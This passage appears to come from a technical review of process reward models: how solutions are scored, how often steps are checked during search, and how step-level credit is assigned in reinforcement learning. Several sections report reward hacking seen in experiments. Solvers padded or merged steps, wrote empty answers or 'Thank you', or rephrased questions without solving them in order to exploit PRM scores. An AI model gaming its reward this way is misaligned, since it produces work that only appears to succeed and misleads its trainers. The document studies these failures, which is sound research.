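CFPRM and HRM both add merged samples to the original ones, so their PRMs get more training than the baselines. For long solutions, CFPRM at C = 2 adds about 50% more samples. In the experiment with automatic labels, HRM trained on about 30% more samples than the PRM and took 120 GPU-hours instead of 84. Neither paper includes a baseline with the same number of samples, so neither shows that step size caused the gains.

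The merged samples may also contain little new information. A PRM also reads the earlier steps, so apart from any markers between steps, it sees the same text whether it is scoring step 4 alone or steps 3–4 together. Under the last-label rule, both samples also have the same label. With cross-entropy or squared error, merging then mainly gives extra weight to the steps at the ends of windows. Removing the markers could still help if it makes the PRM less sensitive to where the boundaries fall, which is one of the benefits HRM's developers expect. Merging affects the ranking loss more, because it changes which steps the PRM compares.

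More training can produce gains of this size. When Yang and colleagues increased their data from about 1 million labelled steps to 1.7 million, best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.6% to 81.6%, though they added new solutions rather than copies of old ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that accuracy also depends on the length of training: it hardly changed at first, then jumped and kept rising slowly. When they compared datasets, they drew 400,000 samples from each to separate the quality of the data from the quantity, a kind of control that both merging papers lack.

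There is also some evidence that repeated samples add little. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* compared one pass through 565,000 solutions with four passes through a random quarter of them. The PRM trained on the full set did moderately better, and the one trained on the quarter got slightly worse towards the end of training. But the full set contained 3.17 million labelled steps, about four times as many as PRM800K, and repetition may help more when there is less data.

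The results for different window sizes don't show whether CFPRM's gains come from the merging itself or from the extra samples it adds. Windows of four steps add half as many samples as windows of two, so CFPRM should gain less at C = 4 if the extra samples produce the gain. But it should also gain less if coarse steps are harder to learn from. A better test would train the baseline on the original steps plus a second copy of every step that ends a window. If that PRM did as well as CFPRM, the merging itself would have contributed nothing.

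## Scoring whole solutions and deciding how often to check

A trained PRM returns one score per step, but best-of-N needs one score per solution. For a solution with step scores r₁, …, rₙ, the usual rules are:

| Rule | Score of the solution |
|---|---|
| Product | r₁·r₂·…·rₙ |
| Minimum | The lowest rᵢ |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n |
| Geometric mean | The nth root of the product |
| Last score | rₙ |

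The next table applies them to invented scores. In the first two rows, every step scores 0.98. In the other two, the PRM gives one step before the last a score of 0.1, indicating a possible error.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, no suspected error | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 16 steps, no suspected error | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
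| 5 steps, one at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 16 steps, one at 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The product penalizes the longer solution even though the PRM gave none of its steps a low score. A five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.8 would get 0.74 and beat it. The mean has the opposite weakness, because a suspected error barely lowers the score when the other 15 steps are good. The 16-step solution with the error would average 0.93 and beat a correct five-step solution whose steps all score 0.92.

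The minimum catches the error at either length, but splitting a step can change the minimum. If a step scores 0.81 and its two halves score 0.9 each, the product stays at 0.81 and the minimum rises to 0.9. More steps also mean more chances for a false alarm, and one very low step score is enough to give a correct solution a low overall score under either method.

### Why the product should not depend on the cuts

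Lightman and colleagues defined the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as the product of the step scores. This is the chain rule of probability, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, write it out. Let h(t) be the probability that step t is wrong, given that all earlier steps are right. The probability that a solution with n steps contains no error is then

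S(n) = (1 − h(1))·(1 − h(2))·…·(1 − h(n)).

Now merge steps t and t + 1. The merged step is right only if both parts are, so its probability of being right, given that everything before it is right, is

(1 − h(t))·(1 − h(t + 1)).

If the scores are the true conditional probabilities, a merged step's score equals the product of the two scores it replaces, so merging doesn't change the product for the whole solution. Merging can continue until the whole solution is a single step with the score S(n). Every way of dividing the solution into steps therefore gives the same product.

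If both rows of the table describe the same solution, the drop from 0.90 to 0.72 must therefore come from errors in the scores. Five steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.904, and 16 steps would have to average about 0.994 to match it. A PRM that gives 0.98 to any step that looks fine, however little it contains, will give a solution a lower score when it is split into more steps. Existing PRMs may do worse. According to *CoLD* (2025), the length of a step inflates its score whether or not the step is correct, so short steps would score lower than long ones when they should usually score higher.

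The derivation also assumes that later text doesn't change the verdict on earlier steps. This assumption can fail when a merged step contains both an error and its correction.

A further condition is that each step is scored as if the earlier steps were right. PRM800K roughly meets it, because its labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the PRM was trained on few steps that relied on an error. A PRM that also learned to give low scores to every later step that relied on an error would count one mistake several times, and more times if the steps were smaller.

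Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a model, CRM, to predict h(t) directly. The training raises S(n) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong answers, so it corrects scores whose product is too low. With 128 candidate solutions to each problem in MATH500, CRM picked a right answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With another generator, CRM scored 50.6% and the PRM 47.6%. On altered grade-school problems, CRM did 2.0 points better than the PRM with one generator and 0.4 points worse with the other. The team didn't vary the step size, so they didn't test whether this training makes the product less sensitive to how solutions are cut into steps.

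### Success probabilities need a different rule

Each success probability already predicts the final answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and the chain rule doesn't justify it. Suppose a correct solution has exact success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 after its five steps. Their product is 0.22, although the solution is certainly right. Adding four boundaries between the existing ones, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, lowers the product to 0.07. The product therefore depends on how one divides the solution, even when every probability is exact. The last score is 1 in both cases because the final prefix is always the whole solution.

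Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba make the same argument against multiplying rollout scores or taking their minimum. They compared the product, the minimum and the last score on their PRMs. The last score did clearly better than the other two with rollout labels, but worse with labels from people or a judging model. Two earlier papers fit this pattern. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found the last score best for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked much better with MATH-SHEPHERD's labels than with PRM800K's.

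*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also reports that the product and the minimum did poorly with rollout labels. Rules that emphasize high scores did better, including one that sums log(r/(1 − r)) over the steps. But this sum depends heavily on step size, and it tends to favor smaller steps, whereas the product favors larger ones. Five steps at 0.98 give about 19, and 16 such steps give 62. If one of the 16 steps scores 0.1 instead, the total is still 56, far higher than for the five-step solution with no low-scoring step.

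If only the last step's score counts, the PRM works like an ORM. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* still found that its PRM beat an actual ORM, perhaps because training on steps helped the model learn to judge solutions. Using the lowest step score can also amount to checking the answer. In four published PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions.

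Developers don't always match the rule to the labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for every PRM trained to classify steps as right or wrong, including the one from MATH-SHEPHERD, whose labels come from rollouts. It uses the minimum for models whose scores can be any real number.

### How much the rule matters

For the PRM800K model, the choice made almost no difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, and counted neutral steps as either positive or negative. The table gives best-of-1,860 accuracy on their 500 test problems:

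| Neutral steps count as | Product (%) | Minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Negative | 77.4 | 77.8 |

The best and worst results differ by four problems. The team acknowledged that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. This bias may have done little harm because one generator produced all the solutions in the same format, and a length penalty can change the ranking only if the candidates differ in their number of steps.

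Different rules did best in comparisons on other material. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on labels from a judging model and tested it on questions from 14 subjects, including law and biology. The minimum did better overall than the mean and the last score, both in best-of-N and in a *weighted vote*, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. They didn't test the product. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* generally found that the product worked well for weighted votes and the minimum for best-of-N. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best among five rules.

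In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested the length effect more directly by deleting steps. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, a gain of 43%, even if the argument needs that step. The geometric mean rises by only 5%, from 0.82 to 0.87, and deleting a step that scored above 0.82 would lower it. This calculation keeps the other scores fixed, but a PRM may lower them if it detects the gap.

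To find out what happens in practice, Zheng used sets of 32 solutions to grade-school and competition problems. He deleted one step from a solution, put the shortened copy in place of another candidate and had the PRM score it afresh. With seven PRMs and two sets of problems, the product changed its choice more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The size of the effect depended on the PRM:

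| PRM and problems | Choice changed, product (%) | Choice changed, geometric mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 5.9 |
| MATH-SHEPHERD, GSM8K | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

The two Qwen differences are small enough to be due to chance. The PRMs were also somewhat sensitive to gaps. On GSM8K, deleting a necessary step raised the product 16 to 41 percentage points less often than deleting a redundant one.

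The choice between the product and the geometric mean may not matter to a builder who only wants right answers. On the original sets of solutions, the Qwen PRM picked 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K with either rule. On MATH500, it picked 372 out of 500 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean, though the selected solutions differed on 216 problems. The choice matters more to someone who will show the solution to a reader or train a model on it, since the product can favour solutions that leave reasoning out.

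### Checking while the model writes

Best-of-N uses the PRM only on finished solutions. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, the PRM scores them, and only the best few continue. Guided decoding can check even more often, after each token.

Beam search compares partial solutions with the same number of steps, so multiplying their step scores doesn't penalize length. But after three steps, a solution written in coarse steps may be almost finished while another has only stated its plan. A PRM trained on rollouts will tend to give the one further along a higher score, because less can still go wrong. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) ranks partial solutions by their mean step score and uses the same rule for finished ones, which may differ in their number of steps.

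Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, made the interval between checks adjustable. Their method, Variable-Granularity Search (VG-Search), checks after every g steps, where a blank line ends a step. It keeps B₁ partial solutions and writes B₂ continuations of each:

1. Start with B₁·B₂ candidates.
2. Score them with the PRM and keep the best B₁.
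3. Extend each of these by g − 1 steps without checking.
4. Write B₂ versions of the next step for each.
5. Return to point 2 until the solutions are complete.

With g = 1, point 3 doesn't apply and the method is ordinary beam search. When g is the length of the whole solution, the method is strictly best-of-N only if B₂ = 1, though Chen and colleagues equate the two. With B₂ = 4, the final candidates come in groups of four that differ only in their last step.

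A simple model shows why the best interval depends on the generator. Suppose that the checker is perfect and the generator rewrites each stretch of g steps until all of them are right. If each step is right with probability p, a stretch takes 1/pᵍ attempts on average, so a 12-step solution requires 12/pᵍ written steps:

| Chance that a step is right | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 23 | 175 |
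| 98% | 12.2 | 12.8 | 15.3 |

Without checks before the end, the weaker generator wastes a lot of work and the stronger one wastes little. But each check by an imperfect PRM risks discarding a good partial solution. If the PRM discards the only good one in 1% of checks, the search loses it 11% of the time over 12 checks and 4% of the time over four.

This risk has shown up in experiments. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that beam search got worse on a set of science questions as its budget grew, and notes that more computation can hurt when a search optimizes hard for the highest noisy score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) mentions several other experiments in which beam search had shortcomings, as well as proposals to add randomness or account for the PRM's uncertainty.

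### What fewer checks save

Chen and colleagues estimate the computation for one problem as

C = 2·B₁·(L/g)·[T·(g − 1 + B₂)·P_G + α·B₂·P_V],

where L is the number of steps in a solution, T the number of tokens per step, P_G and P_V the numbers of parameters in the generator and the PRM, and α the cost of one check in tokens. The table uses L = 12, T = 50, B₁ = 16, B₂ = 4, a generator with 7 billion parameters and a PRM with 1.5 billion. Like the paper, it sets α to 1.

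| | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of checking | 12 | 4 |
| Steps written | 768 | 384 |
| Steps scored by the PRM | 768 | 256 |
| Generator's computation (trillion operations) | 538 | 269 |
| PRM's computation (trillion operations) | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Checking every third step halves the total compute. Almost all of the saving comes from the generator, which writes four alternatives for only one step in three. Setting α to 1 understates the PRM's compute, because the PRM has to read the whole step and not just one token. If it read every new token once, its share of the total would rise to about 18%, and g = 3 would still halve the total. In VG-Search, g determines both how often the search branches and how often it checks, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

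Chen and colleagues also argue that many checks are redundant. For one PRM, over half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a good PRM should give steady scores while the reasoning is sound and a much lower score at an error. Most checks will therefore barely change the score, but the few that do are the useful ones, and nobody knows beforehand which those are.

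### Which interval worked best

The search experiments are more informative. Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models on MATH500:

| Generator | PRM | Best interval with a medium or large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (strong) | 1.5 billion parameters | g = 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (medium) | 7 billion parameters | g = 2; g = 4 did harm |
| Llama-3.2-3B (weak) | 1.5 billion parameters | g = 1 |

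The simple model predicts this order. But the generators may also format their work differently, and Llama had a more detailed prompt that specified the form of the answer. A blank-line step may therefore contain a different amount of reasoning for Llama than for Qwen, so g = 1 and g = 3 are not directly comparable across generators.

The paper claims that, for the strong generator, peak accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with g = 3 than with g = 1. Its other figures don't support so large a gain. It reports about 88% for g = 3 and 87.5% for g = 1, with g = 3 using a quarter of the computation. These are points on two curves and may not be the peaks. But if g = 1 reached 87.5%, a peak 4 points higher would be at least 91.5%, and the best result for the same two models in the paper's main comparison is 90.8%, even with g chosen on the test problems.

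A fairer version of that comparison chose g for each level of difficulty on 250 separate problems:

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N (%) | Beam search (%) | DVTS (%) | VG-Search (%) | VG-Search's computation compared with beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 51 |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 51 |
| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 59 |

DVTS is a version of beam search that explores more varied solutions. VG-Search's best accuracy was 1.1 points higher than beam search's, and at equal numbers of solutions it beat DVTS by less than a point, which amounts to two to five problems. These gains are small and may be partly due to chance. The saving in computation is much larger, and it follows from the formula for computation as long as accuracy doesn't fall.

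With a large compute budget, a bigger PRM that checked every second step did better than a small one that checked every step. Putting the saved compute into a better PRM also helped more than putting it into extra continuations.

The evidence on whether harder problems need more frequent checks is mixed. On MATH500 they did, and at low budgets the hardest problems often needed g = 1 or 2 to keep 95% of beam search's accuracy. On AIME, a harder competition, all three pairs tended to do better with fewer checks at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the PRM is less reliable on them. There were only 90 AIME problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by more than a percentage point.

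VG-Search keeps g fixed throughout a solution. On the 20! problem, it would check as often during the routine counting of primes as around the factorization of 200,000, where the model made its mistake.

### A theory of the best checking frequency

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) try to derive the best checking frequency mathematically. Their framework, GRACE, assumes that finer checks are more accurate but use more compute, leaving less for candidate solutions. They conclude that coarse checks are better below a certain compute budget and fine checks are better above it, and that this threshold is lower for harder problems.

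The central formula gives the probability of ending up with a right answer as

F = 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ·(1 − P_sel),

where N is the number of candidates, δ the chance that a single candidate is right, and P_sel the chance that the checker identifies a right one. This can't be correct. With one candidate and a perfect checker, F is 1 even if the model solves the problem only 10% of the time, but no checker can make a wrong solution right. If P_sel applies to the cases where at least one candidate is right, the formula should be

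F = [1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ]·P_sel.

For δ = 0.3, four candidates and P_sel = 0.8, this gives 61%, while the published formula gives 95%.

The threshold's formula has a cost in the numerator and a squared cost in the denominator, so its units are 1/cost and it can't be compared with a budget. Counting in thousands of tokens instead of single tokens would multiply the threshold by 1,000 and divide the budget by 1,000. Krasniqi and colleagues also call δ "difficulty", although a high δ means an easy problem. They state that the threshold falls as δ rises, so by their own definition easier problems have lower thresholds, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

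Even with correct algebra, the theory would assume much of what it is meant to explain. It takes for granted that accuracy always rises with the number of checks, but dividing solutions into smaller steps can cause more false alarms and leave claims incomplete. The algorithm also finishes every candidate solution before scoring it, so it cannot stop bad ones early, which is the main reason to check during a search.

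The experiments don't show the predicted switch either. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for best-of-N with an ORM and beam search with a PRM:

| Problems | Candidates | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that the PRM did better on both kinds of problem with the larger budget, but their results show it still trailed the ORM by 2.3 points on easy problems. In these results, which method was better depended on the difficulty of the problem, not the budget. The ORM and the PRM were also separately trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking more often. Their adaptive method beat the best fixed one by 2.4 points on MATH500. Its 3.4-point gain on AIME came from one problem out of 30.

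GRACE and VG-Search also differ on how often to check as the budget grows. GRACE recommends more frequent checks, whereas Chen and colleagues found that less frequent checks worked better, because a wider search can still succeed after missing some errors. Their result is stronger evidence, since they varied the interval while keeping the generator and the PRM the same. A builder can repeat their test with little compute by trying a few intervals on a few hundred held-out problems with the models and budget they plan to use.

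## Giving feedback on each step during training

In reinforcement learning, a PRM's scores change how the solver (the model in training) writes, whereas using a PRM to rank finished solutions leaves them unchanged. The solver samples solutions, and each update makes high-reward text more likely and low-reward text less likely. If the reward depends on the number of steps, the solver learns to write more or fewer steps, whether or not its mathematics improves.

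### How summed rewards pay for padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, often with a discount on later ones. Suppose that a PRM gives 0.9 to every step that looks right and 0.1 to a wrong one. Without a discount, the totals are:

| Solution | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 4.5 |
| The same text cut into 16 steps | 14.4 |
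| Correct, 5 steps plus 5 restatements | 9.0 |
| Wrong answer, 16 steps with one error | 13.6 |

When step scores are summed, splitting the same text into more steps can triple the reward, and a long wrong solution can score three times as much as a short correct one. Subtracting 1 from every score rewards having fewer steps instead. A good step that scored 0.9 then scores −0.1, so five such steps total −0.5, sixteen total −1.6, and an empty answer gets the highest total, 0.

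Both kinds of failure have occurred in experiments. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that PRM rewards led to unnecessary steps and nonsensical text. Its remedies include bounding the total reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) based 40% of the reward on the average step score and 60% on the verdict on the solution, but the number of steps still rose steadily. Averaging doesn't directly reward extra steps, but one wrong step lowers the average less in a longer solution. The PRM in that experiment also missed more errors as solutions grew longer. Another reward scheme, with no penalty tied to steps, led the solver to write single-step solutions.

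The labels used to train a PRM can affect how the solver fails. When Gadetsky and colleagues rewarded a solver only with a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, the solver learned to give empty or meaningless answers. When they instead used a PRM trained in the same way on labels from their unsupervised model, the solver put its whole solution into one long step.

### Rewarding the change in success probability

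Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it raises the success probability. If pᵢ is the success probability after step i and p₀ the probability before the solution starts, the reward and its total are

rᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and r₁ + … + rₙ = pₙ − p₀.

Every intermediate value cancels, so the total doesn't depend on where the cuts fall. The correct solution in the earlier example has success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 after its five steps, and 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 at four extra cuts. Suppose it starts at 0.4.

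| Reward for a step | Total, 5 steps | Total, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 3.8 | 6.85 |
| Change in success probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A restatement that leaves the probability unchanged earns no reward. Making an error and then correcting it earns no net reward either, because the correction only regains what the error lost.

Step boundaries still determine how the total reward is divided. Suppose an error lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.3, and the next line restores it to 0.8. If the two lines are separate steps, they earn −0.5 and +0.5, and the solver learns to avoid the error. If they form one step, the reward is 0 and the solver gets no signal to avoid it. However, very short steps can produce small changes in probability that are hard to distinguish from rollout noise.

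Setlur and colleagues add this reward to the ordinary outcome reward, and they measure the change with a different model, which they call the *prover*. If the solver were its own prover, the added reward would push training in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. A prover that is too strong is also useless because it succeeds from almost any step, good or bad, and one that is too weak fails from all of them. One way to get a suitable prover is to let the solver make K attempts and count a success if any of them works. A success probability of p then becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, this gives:

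| Attempts K | Before the step | After the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The team trained solvers with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with one step per line. Adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over the outcome reward alone, and the solver needed about a sixth of the training samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier work with automatically labelled PRMs gained only 1 to 2 points. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both solvers, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps train.

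The team also tried rewarding the success probability itself, estimated using strong provers. The solver learned to keep rephrasing the question instead of solving it. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because a strong prover could still solve the problem afterward. The experiments didn't vary the step size, so the evidence that progress rewards work with different ways of dividing a solution into steps comes from the algebra.

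### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the PRM's ordinary scores and replace the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score, a rule that builders also use for ranking solutions. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

Extra good steps can't raise this credit. To fit the method into existing software, the team gives each score a weight that grows as the score falls,

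rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums the weighted scores as usual. When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step.

The paper illustrates the difference with a nine-step solution from training, using T = 1. The first three steps are planning and the other six carry out the calculation. This PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps.

| Step | PRM's score | Credit from summing | Credit from PURE |
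|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing step rewards makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the solver learns to plan without solving anything. PURE makes the whole solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step. However, correct steps before the worst one also lose credit.

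Training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the solver averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. PURE, with the same PRM, remained stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent for three solvers and three sources of reward:

| Solver | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM, plus answers for a tenth of the problems |
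|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The paper reports 49.3 for the second solver with the PRM only, but its five scores average 48.3. That solver's 5-point gain from combining the two rewards comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it solved 33 of 40 problems instead of 24. Without AMC23, its three results are within a point of each other. For the other two solvers, the combination still leads by 2.5 to 3.5 points. The speed benefit is clearer, since training with the PRM matched the accuracy of training on answers only in about 30% as many updates.

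PURE delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. With PRM rewards alone, the solver eventually learned to get high scores by writing nothing, or something like "Thank you". Also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this.

Changing the *baseline*, the typical reward that training subtracts to see whether a solution did better than usual, caused a different failure. The team subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6 and the average reward per step is 0.1. A three-step solution keeps 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while a 16-step one ends up with 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The solver learned to write one very long step, so the PRM could only judge the solution as a whole. Calculating the baseline per token instead removed this penalty for adding steps.

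### Whole answers, segments and tokens

A builder can also credit parts of a solution without a PRM, by working out how each part affected the final result. The coarsest method in common use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek. The solver writes a group of solutions to one problem, and every token of solution i gets the same credit,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

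where rᵢ depends on the final answer.

Leading developers have succeeded with rewards for whole answers. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, and Cheng and colleagues give Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 as another example. The R1 paper lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. In 2026, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* still described the use of trained PRMs in reinforcement learning as limited, because step labels are expensive and solvers learn to exploit the scores.

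At the other extreme, a method can credit each token separately. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict success after every token, but its predictions are often poor. Sampling continuations avoids the need for that network but takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), token-level sampling requires K continuations for each of L tokens. With nine continuations per token, a 400-token solution needs 3,600 continuations, compared with 36 when sampling only at the boundaries of a solution that has four.

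Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, use units between these extremes. They credit each segment with the change in the solver's own probability of success. For short solutions, they end a segment after every five tokens to which the solver gave a low probability, identifying these tokens much as AdaptiveStep does. When they trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on grade-school problems, ending a segment after every two such tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, but ending one after every 100 worked much worse. Using five also worked better than splitting solutions at line breaks or into segments of equal length, even though it used the fewest samples.

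Part of the advantage over GRPO has nothing to do with segments. Guo and colleagues apply the credit only to the uncertain tokens, and they tested this change separately:

| Method | Credit on all tokens (%) | Credit on uncertain tokens only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Segments | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segments add 9.3 points in the first column and 3.1 in the second. A developer who can't do extra sampling could therefore get most of the improvement by ignoring the tokens the solver predicted with high confidence.

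The segment formula is the same as the progress reward with the solver as its own prover, which Setlur and colleagues expected to add nothing to the outcome reward. The two results are compatible because Setlur and colleagues' argument concerns the average update over many samples, while each real update relies on a few. Crediting segments probably makes those updates less noisy.

Long solutions need a cheaper way of sampling. Guo and colleagues build a tree in which the solver writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways. This gives 216 solutions that share much of their text. A segment's value is the average success of everything that follows it, and its credit is its value minus the average of its siblings. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, depending on how many tokens it may use in the test:

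| Token limit | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Segment tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With a large token budget, the two methods differ by four problems out of 500. Segment credit mainly trained the solver to reach answers in fewer tokens, which fits the idea that such credit can penalize useless passages in a correct solution.

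These segments can end in the middle of an equation, which doesn't matter for estimating a success probability. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) still argues that each segment should be a complete thought, and has the solver mark where each one ends. Its method returns to a faulty point and retries from there, so segments need to end where a retry makes sense.

### The same judgments at two levels

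Most of these comparisons change several things besides the unit of credit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, come closer to isolating it. They trained agents that search medical literature before answering, and a judging model checked the reasoning against criteria reviewed by a medical expert. One version added up the judgments for the whole episode. The other credited each turn, which consists of some reasoning and then a search or an answer, only for the criteria that applied to it. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven medical benchmarks:

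| Solver | Outcome only | Plus credit per episode | Plus credit per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, first fine-tuned on good examples | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, first fine-tuned on good examples | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

The same kind of feedback had almost no effect, or even did harm, when it applied to the whole episode, probably because an early search was then penalized for a careless conclusion several turns later. Crediting each turn separately helped much less after fine-tuning, with gains of 1.1 and 2.1 points over the outcome reward. The per-turn version also compared each turn with similar turns in other episodes, but adding only that comparison to the per-episode version helped little.

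A method can also combine both levels. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the weight on each level from turn to turn, based on how improbable the agent's response was compared with the episode's average.

### Steps hidden in GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that GRPO, even when it rewards only whole answers, gives step-level credit wherever solutions share an opening. Suppose a solver writes six solutions and two are right, so the average reward is 1/3. Three of the six, including both right ones, begin with "200,000 = 2·10⁵". Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives this opening credits of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in the three solutions, which add up to 1. The total would be the same if the opening's credit in each solution were its own success rate minus the group's, 2/3 − 1/3. The three solutions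 therefore work like rollouts from the shared opening. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

The length of these hidden steps depends on where solutions happen to diverge. Text that no other solution shares gets only the outcome credit, however many errors and corrections it contains. In an experiment with 6,700 groups of six solutions, 99.8% of the groups had some shared opening, but a single common word is enough for that. The proportion of shared text, a more useful measure, grew considerably during training.

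They also see a flaw in this hidden credit. If three solutions share an opening and only one succeeds, the opening can lose credit three times over, which makes the successful solution less likely too. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's credit by the number of solutions that share it. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised a Qwen model's average from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. A Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the averages are uncertain. The change also has a theoretical drawback, because counting common openings more often makes the average update follow the solver's expected reward.

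### Cutting at entropy peaks

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, bring the PRM back and combine it with GRPO. They cut each solution at up to five of the tokens where the solver's entropy was highest, at least ten tokens apart, so a solver can't earn more by writing more steps. A published Qwen PRM scores each segment from 0 to 1. Every token in a segment with score r gets the credit

A = (r − 0.5)/0.289 + (R − mean R of the group),

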